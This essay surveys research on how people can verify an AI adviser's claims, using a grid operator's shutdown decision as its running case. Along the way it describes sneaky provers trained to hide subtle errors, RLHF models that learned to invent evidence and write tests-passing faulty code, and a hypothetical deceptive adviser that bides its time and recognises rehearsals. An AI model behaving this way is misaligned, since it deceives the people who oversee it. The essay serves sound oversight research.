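*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned interactive proofs into a training game for neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that position. When there was no plus, the prover sent the position of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

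Anil and colleagues prove that the game leads to a complete and sound checking method if the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the case and before the prover decides how to argue. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. The operator could likewise commit first by writing down what evidence would convince her before she reads the system's case.

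Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested a version of this game on school mathematics problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, training the prover took about 1,000 times as much computing power as training the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, then instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They also trained the next verifier on these wrong solutions, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

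In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over successive rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky prover first gave five times nine as 36. Two rounds later its multiplication was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted this answer. A false case for the shutdown could likewise consist of correct calculations on a figure copied wrongly from a log.

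### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. The participants saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and did not learn whether they had judged correctly. The researchers excluded four people whose results were no better than guessing.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

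In the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, the model solved far more problems than it had before training, and its solutions were about as easy for people to check as they had been then, but no easier.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained with the game solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It could easily outweigh the benefit to a decision maker. If two advisers gave yes-or-no recommendations with these accuracies, someone checking the 60 per cent adviser would need to reach the right verdict 80 per cent of the time to match someone who always followed the 80 per cent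 adviser.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but they call the pilot study behind this result potentially flawed. Its ten participants had a minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so an intruder who could change the monitoring system's instructions might be able to use that skill.

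The method also depended on the gap between prover and verifier. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions became hard to read. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Nobody knows how the gap between an operator and a network-monitoring system compares with the gaps at which the method worked.

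Training also requires problems with known answers, which the grid company has for routine alarms but not for emergency shutdowns. The company would have to hope that a model trained to explain routine alarms clearly would also explain shutdowns clearly, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test. They also note that some judgments, such as recognising a particular face, are hard to justify in words.

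### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers, and the translator learns to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the final answer.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, also on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator's versions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A model they trained with the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary model could not reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could explain part of its low score.

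Kim and Lee did no experiments with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but short, structured solutions can still be wrong. Their experiment therefore shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not that a person could check the translations more reliably.

Another problem is that, in the theoretical version of the game, the translator is rewarded more for a more convincing case even when it must defend a wrong answer from the solver. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both the faithful and the sneaky translator are then trying to trick the verifier. If the monitoring system had mistaken a sensor fault for an attack, such a translator would give the operator the clearest possible argument for a needless blackout.

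### Proving each answer

All of these results are averages over many problems. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* that a model's average accuracy does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. They propose self-proving models, which must prove to a fixed verification program that each answer is correct. The model may fail to find a proof on some inputs, but the program's soundness holds for every input. An adviser's good record on other decisions would therefore not help it get a lie about one decision accepted.

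*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a paper since retitled, describes training a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof can be very short. For example, 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 because it divides both and equals 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so none can be larger than 6. Someone who didn't know how to find the answer could check this proof in seconds.

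A single decision needs this kind of guarantee, but self-proving models rely on verifiers that people design by hand, as Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. People can design a verifier for the greatest common divisor because it has an exact definition, but nobody can write a program that accepts every justified shutdown and rejects every needless one.

### A person reviewing one fixed claim

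Zhang and colleagues use a person as the verifier. An AI system makes a claim, which then stays fixed, and the person has at most *T* rounds to check it. This round budget reflects her limited time and attention. In each round, she asks for a detail and checks it. She rejects the claim if any check fails or if she runs out of rounds before she has enough evidence to accept it. She can also ask the system to explain something, but explanations use up rounds and don't count as evidence.

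Her evidence starts at 1. Suppose that a false claim has at most a chance *q* of passing a check that she carries out correctly, and that she carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*. Assuming the worst about her mistakes, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Each passed check multiplies her evidence by 1/*q̄*, and she accepts the claim when it reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest chance of false acceptance she will tolerate. If *δ* is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

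In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that the operator will then accept a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the system uses. The bound holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1, bets at fair odds or worse and never borrows has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. When the claim is false, each check is like one of these bets, and the system cannot improve the odds by adapting its answers to what she has already asked.

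The second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest system gives an adequate answer with probability *a* in each round, and the operator needs *K* passed checks, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*^. Each extra check weakens this guarantee because the system could answer badly or she could make a mistake.

A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim has a 20 per cent chance of passing a correct check, and the reviewer carries out roughly 98 per cent of checks correctly. A review of two to 11 checks then keeps false acceptance below 10 per cent and false rejection below 20 per cent. If the reviewer's total effort is fixed, a longer review also leaves less effort for each check, so her error rate may rise.

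Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with language models in both roles, and the verifying model did not use their acceptance rule. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1 per cent of these answers. When they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

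Harder questions gave worse results, even though Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, and 25 per cent of its right ones. That difference could also be due to chance, but Haiku showed no sign of favouring right answers. These tests are a reason to doubt that questioning a system freely protects someone who doesn't understand the subject. They don't contradict the theorems, because Haiku chose its own questions and had no checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

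### Two hundred controllers

The theorems require checks whose chance of exposing a false claim is known in advance, which random sampling provides. Suppose the monitoring system reports that intruders have altered the firmware, or built-in software, on all 200 controllers that protect the region's transformers. The operator picks controllers at random from the company's own list. An engineer compares the firmware on each one with a trusted copy, and the claim passes the check if the two differ.

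If at least 10 per cent of the controllers are unaltered, each check has at most a 90 per cent chance of passing. The chance that 29 checks all pass is then at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. With 28 checks it would be just over 5 per cent, so 29 is the smallest number that meets a 5 per cent limit if the engineers make no mistakes. With ten crews already at the right substations, each would inspect about three controllers, which may be possible within two hours.

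Small error rates add up over 29 checks. If an engineer fails to notice altered firmware 2 per cent of the time, a true claim passes all 29 checks only 56 per cent of the time. If the error rate is 0.2 per cent, the figure is 94 per cent.

Suppose the operator's odds are 19 to 1 that all 200 controllers are altered rather than only 180, and that engineers miss either 0.2 or 2 per cent of alterations. If all 29 checks pass, her odds rise to about 400 to 1 at either error rate. If one fails, they fall to about 1.1 to 1 at the lower rate but only to about 9 to 1 at the higher rate, because a failed check is then more likely to be an engineer's mistake than a real exception.

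She can fix much of this by having a second engineer inspect any controller that fails. If each engineer independently misses 2 per cent of alterations, both will miss the same one one time in 2,500, and a true claim will pass all 29 checks about 99 per cent of the time. The second inspection slightly raises the chance of overlooking a real exception, but a few extra checks can offset this.

However, she should not rely too heavily on error rates from training exercises. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires a bound on human error that holds in every situation the prover could create, which an average success rate doesn't provide. A dishonest system could give accurate answers but present them in ways people are more likely to misread.

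Random checks are poor at finding a rare exception. If only one controller is unaltered, inspecting 29 different controllers finds it 14.5 per cent of the time, and it takes 190 inspections to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If the schedule could break just one of them and the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, she needs 332 random checks to bring the chance of missing it down to the 5 per cent limit. If only a fifth of her checks are random and the rest follow up on things that look suspicious, she needs 1,663 checks in total, because the follow-ups add no guaranteed evidence. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

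Interactive proofs for calculations avoid this weakness by rewriting the calculation, often as polynomials, so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree 200 or less can agree at no more than 200 points, so comparing them at one random point out of a million would miss the difference at most once in 5,000 tries. A similar comparison could quickly show whether one controller's firmware differs from the trusted copy by even a single character. But it would not show the condition of the other 199 controllers, so someone still has to examine each one that matters.

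One clean controller probably doesn't matter to the shutdown decision. If the engineers find 28 altered controllers and one clean one, the claim that all 200 are altered is false and the protocol rejects it, but the operator has excellent evidence of an attack. She could ask instead whether more than 90 per cent are altered, but then she couldn't reject the claim after one failed check. The claim would still be true if ten controllers were clean, and in that case all 29 checks would pass only 23 per cent of the time. She needs to know how many altered controllers it takes to destroy the transformers, and whether the sample shows that there are at least that many.

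### Claims that nobody can check in this way

Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false and that the reviewer has the means to check. They exclude contested judgments, claims whose evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. They also warn that checking a claim against a source does not show that the source is correct. If the intruders had replaced the trusted copy of the firmware, the engineers could carry out every comparison correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

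The presence of malicious code is therefore the easiest to prove of the five claims behind the shutdown recommendation. To support the claim that the code can destroy transformers, the system could also supply the command that triggers it, which engineers could run on a spare controller connected to test equipment. One successful run would show that the code can send the destructive signal, but the rest of the grid might still stop the signal from doing damage.

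Checking the firmware on the controllers would not show what the attackers intend, because it would be the same whether they planted the code to use tonight, to keep for a future war, or to frighten the company into shutting down the grid. A message in which the attackers set a time would be useful evidence, but they could have written it to deceive her, and she has no random test that a false message would probably fail.

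She also has no record against which to check the forecast that the transformers will fail tonight unless she cuts the power. She can check the inputs, such as the load on each transformer, and have someone repeat the calculation. But even a correct calculation depends on assumptions about what the attackers will do and how damaged equipment will behave, and she cannot test those assumptions before the deadline.

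The protocol also relies on someone to weigh the harm of each kind of mistake and set acceptable rates of false acceptance and false rejection before the review starts. If the operator accepted a 25 per cent risk of believing a false claim about the controllers, she would need only 14 checks instead of 29. With engineers who miss 2 per cent of alterations, a true claim would then survive 75 per cent of the time instead of 56. The shorter review may well be better, since missing a real attack would probably do more harm than a needless night without power, but inspecting the controllers cannot settle how to weigh those harms.

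## What real decisions add that the experiments leave out

In the human studies of debate, people usually judged one factual question in a few minutes, and the researchers already knew the answer. The grid operator has more time, but she has to settle several questions, and some of them are about what will happen that night.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

Tasks in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes on average. Debates in the study by Carro and colleagues were at most 600 words long, which takes two or three minutes to read. At 11 minutes each, the operator could judge a debate on each of the five claims behind the shutdown in 55 minutes and have about an hour left for engineers to check facts. Most of the time would go on reading and questioning, because the AI systems write in seconds.

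A missile warning may leave an officer only minutes to decide. In five minutes, the officer could read a 600-word debate but couldn't check anything in it. Any useful oversight would have to be in place before the warning, such as separate systems that read different sensors.

| Time available | What fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Independent systems already running on separate sensors, and a response agreed beforehand | The systems may share a fault, and nobody has time to find it |
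| Two hours | Written answers from several advisers, one critique with a reply, and inspections by crews already on site | People can check only a few facts |
| Weeks | Several debates before different judges, a full decomposition, and a fresh analysis by outsiders | The situation may change before anyone decides |

This table is based on how long each technique takes, not on experiments that compared deadlines. If the decision-maker has only minutes, finding a way to give them hours may help more than any technique in the first row.

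### Forecasts

Some of the claims behind the shutdown are predictions, such as the claim that the malicious code will run tonight. There appears to be no published experiment in which people judged AI debates about forecasts whose outcomes later became known. The closest evidence comes from studies of models that criticised one another and of people who forecast with a single assistant.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. When the three models were different and had the same information, the typical probability they gave to what happened rose from about 61 to 62 per cent. A gain this consistent would appear by chance about one time in 60, but the researchers made four such comparisons, which weakens the evidence. Groups of three copies of one model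 gained nothing.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports larger gains on 375 questions from prediction markets. Each model received some evidence that the others could learn only through discussion. The method's Brier scores were 12 to 18 per cent better than those of the strongest alternatives, and most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the models had the same evidence. Schneider and Schramm found no advantage from dividing up the information, but their information didn't improve the models' independent forecasts either, so the models had little useful information to share. These results give some support to the earlier suggestion that the operator show her advisers different records, as long as each record is useful.

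Decomposition has also helped a little. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), splitting questions into parts improved a model's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested 991 people on six forecasting questions. Those with a strong AI assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen made people more accurate. But six questions are very few, one of them had an unusually large effect on the results, and nobody argued against the assistant.

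The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to a debate, although the debaters were people. Over four months, 169 forecasters discussed threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. On those questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, though the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

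A good forecasting record can mislead the operator. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A system that reported no attack every night would also have an excellent record until the first attack. The tournament's best-known forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to people's beliefs about long-run risks, so it gave little indication of whose warnings to trust.

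A practical remedy is to look for an earlier event that would show which forecast is better. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side put the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

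The operator could do the same over a shorter period. She could ask the monitoring system to predict what will happen in the next 20 minutes if the attack is real, and ask the challenger to predict what will happen if a sensor is faulty. If the predictions differ, what happens next will give her some evidence before the deadline. This works less well if intruders control the network, because they could make the monitoring system's prediction come true.

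### Values

The recommendation also contains a value judgment, because it weighs a winter night without power for five million people against months without transformers. No later event can show that the system weighed them correctly, so no experiment with an answer key can test this part of its advice.

Debate can still improve the discussion. For example, a challenger could point out that the system had ignored patients who depend on electrical equipment at home. But once both sides agree on the consequences, better evidence cannot settle how much each consequence matters.

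The operator should therefore ask for the probability of an attack and the likely consequences of each option, and leave the weighing to people who answer to the public, who can do much of it in advance. If the company thinks a missed attack would be ten times as bad as a needless blackout, it should cut the power when the chance of an attack is above 9 per cent. A mayor who thinks the blackout would be twice as bad as the missed attack should want the power cut only above 67 per cent. Both would want it cut at 95 per cent, so they need to settle their disagreement only if the chance falls between those two thresholds, for example at 40 per cent.

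### Advisers that learn to convince

An adviser can become misleading without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it had written.

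Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers, but people approved of them more often. On the passage questions, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. With a more general reward, the figure rose from 47 to 70 per cent. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people usually try. These models are now old and the judges had little time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But any adviser that learns from approval has the same incentive to make wrong answers convincing.

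Current systems are much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. AI also persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

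AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed each one by around 90 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

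Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline doesn't help the operator, who has to act within two hours. She might be harder to persuade than the participants, since they were giving opinions on policy and she knows her own grid. But she knows much less about the network traffic behind the recommendation.

Warning the decision-maker that the system is trying to persuade her might not help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Telling people about its persuasive aim did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did roughly halving the length of its replies. It was much less persuasive when it had to argue without evidence. The system was moving people towards the truth, so a persuasive adviser isn't necessarily harmful.

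### Whether an opponent cancels the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a second adviser arguing the other side. The best available evidence on whether one would help is from Rahman and colleagues, whose judges gave up right answers much less often after a debate than after hearing a lone consultant argue for the wrong one, so the opponent prevented most, but not all, of the harm.

More persuasive advisers may help a judge who hears both sides. Recchia and colleagues cite work in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, while Carro and colleagues cite a study in which making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. This makes sense if skilled debaters are good at finding real evidence and exposing their opponents' mistakes. The benefit is less likely if one side is much more skilled or if both are wrong.

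The operator should give both sides the same strict word limit. If the monitoring system made 37 claims and the challenger had room to answer only 12, most of the system's case would go unanswered. A short limit also gives the operator a better chance of checking the claims that matter, though it may leave out evidence that a complicated case needs.

She should also be careful when one adviser gives in to another. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people found an AI persuader more convincing when they saw it persuade a second AI than when they saw it fail. Neither condition differed significantly from the control, so it is unclear whether seeing it succeed made the persuader more convincing, seeing it fail made it less convincing, or both. This is another reason to ask an adviser that changes its answer which fact led to the change.

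### An adviser that can wait

In an experiment, the researchers decide when an adviser argues for a wrong answer. An adviser that misleads deliberately can choose its own moment.

Suppose the monitoring system has given 10,000 correct recommendations on routine alarms. This is good evidence that it is competent. But a system waiting for a particular occasion to act on a hidden aim would have produced the same record as an honest one, so the operator cannot use the record to distinguish them. If she put the chance of a hidden aim at 1 per cent before the first alarm, she should still put it at 1 per cent after the last.

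That 1 per cent matters more than it seems because real emergencies are also rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a real attack will require a shutdown while the system is in service, and a 1 per cent chance that the system will fabricate such an attack. Ignoring unintentional errors, the odds that its first shutdown recommendation is right are only about 5 to 1. The operator might have put them far higher based on the system's record.

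The best remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on the system's past behaviour, such as the random firmware inspections described earlier.

### When a few checks make things worse

An experiment posted online in April 2026 suggests that a judge who can make only a few checks may do worse than one who can make none. Two language models debated 106 questions about invented countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges, also language models, had not read the descriptions of the countries but could ask another model whether a description supported a particular statement.

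| Checks allowed | Stronger judge chose the wrong side | Weaker judge chose the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

When checking misled the stronger judge, it was usually because the checker had rejected a true statement. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine without dispute. The description said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The weaker judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater more.

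The last row comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others, so it doesn't establish that 20 checks are better than five. These results also may not apply to people. The first kind of error was partly due to the checker, and a better one might have avoided it. But people can make the second kind of error too, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did when they became more confident in the wrong ones.

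Before each check, the operator should write down what she would conclude from each possible result. For example, if an engineer finds no record of a repair, that may mean nobody repaired the sensor or nobody recorded the repair. She should also use her few checks on facts that the two sides dispute.

### Rehearsal

By running the practice debates on old alarms suggested earlier, a company would also learn how well its operators use these techniques, and it could add staged attacks. Neither the operators nor the advisers should know the outcomes beforehand. Schneider and Schramm used only events settled after their models' training data ended, and a company could choose its cases the same way.

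A short rehearsal proves little about rare mistakes. An operator who rejected all of 20 wrong recommendations might still accept as many as 14 per cent of them in the long run. She would have to reject 59 in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that she accepts fewer than 5 per cent. The rehearsals also need plenty of correct recommendations, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

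Operators could also practise on forecasts. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* produced 1,499 questions about real events and determined the answers several months later, with an estimated accuracy of 95 per cent. Operators could learn from such questions how far to trust arguments about the future, though most of the questions would have little to do with power grids.

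Rehearsal is better at revealing honest mistakes than deliberate ones because, as with the test alarms described earlier, a deceptive adviser may recognise it.

### Thresholds and defaults

A rule written in advance, such as the acceptance threshold in the protocol Zhang and colleagues propose, makes it harder for an adviser to talk the operator into accepting weak evidence. If anyone changes the claim, the review starts again, so the monitoring system couldn't keep revising its claim to fit whatever the engineers found.

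The protocol rejects a claim when time runs out, so an operator reviewing the claim that the power should be cut would leave it on, which is probably the worse mistake. She could instead review the claim that it is safe to leave the power on, and cut the power if nobody established this by the deadline.

But then anyone who could raise an alarm and delay the review could cause a blackout. The company could prevent this by requiring some evidence before the reversed rule applies, such as engineers finding altered software on at least one controller.

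*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes an AI system that falls back on a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing, when weaker overseers are concerned enough about its preferred action. The system becomes more cautious after each bad outcome, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. This guarantee holds only if there are many decisions with feedback and the fallback is safe enough. The operator has only one decision, and doing nothing could destroy the transformers, so she shouldn't treat inaction as the cautious choice.

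### Smaller steps and more time

The operator may not have to choose between a full blackout and doing nothing. If she began with a milder step, such as disconnecting the control network, and it turned out to be a mistake, she could reverse it with much less disruption. She would also learn something before deciding on the next step, which would bring her closer to the low-stakes setting.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of waiting is small. Suppose a needless blackout does one unit of harm and a missed attack does ten. The operator is 60 per cent confident in the recommendation, and another hour of checking would expose 80 per cent of false alarms without casting doubt on real attacks. Waiting would then prevent 0.32 units of harm on average, but it would also add harm equal to six units multiplied by the chance that a real attack strikes during that hour. She should therefore wait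 only if that chance is below about 5 per cent. If she were 95 per cent confident, it would have to be below about 0.4 per cent.

With an attack predicted within two hours, the chance is probably higher than either figure. Disconnecting the control network first could lower that chance enough to make an hour of checking worthwhile. Steps like this may give her time to use the other techniques, so she should ask for them before she asks for more arguments.

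Taking small steps is also risky, because an adviser could recommend a series of them that are each reasonable but together black out the region. Before taking the first one, the operator should therefore ask for the whole plan and decide how far she will go without stronger evidence.

None of the experiments described so far tested these techniques on a real high-stakes decision. Companies or governments may have run such trials without publishing them. A grid company could start with ordinary alarms, running debates alongside its operators' normal work without showing the operators the verdicts. It could score each verdict once engineers had found the cause of the alarm. A wrong verdict would do no harm, and the company would learn how often debate would have improved on its operators' decisions.
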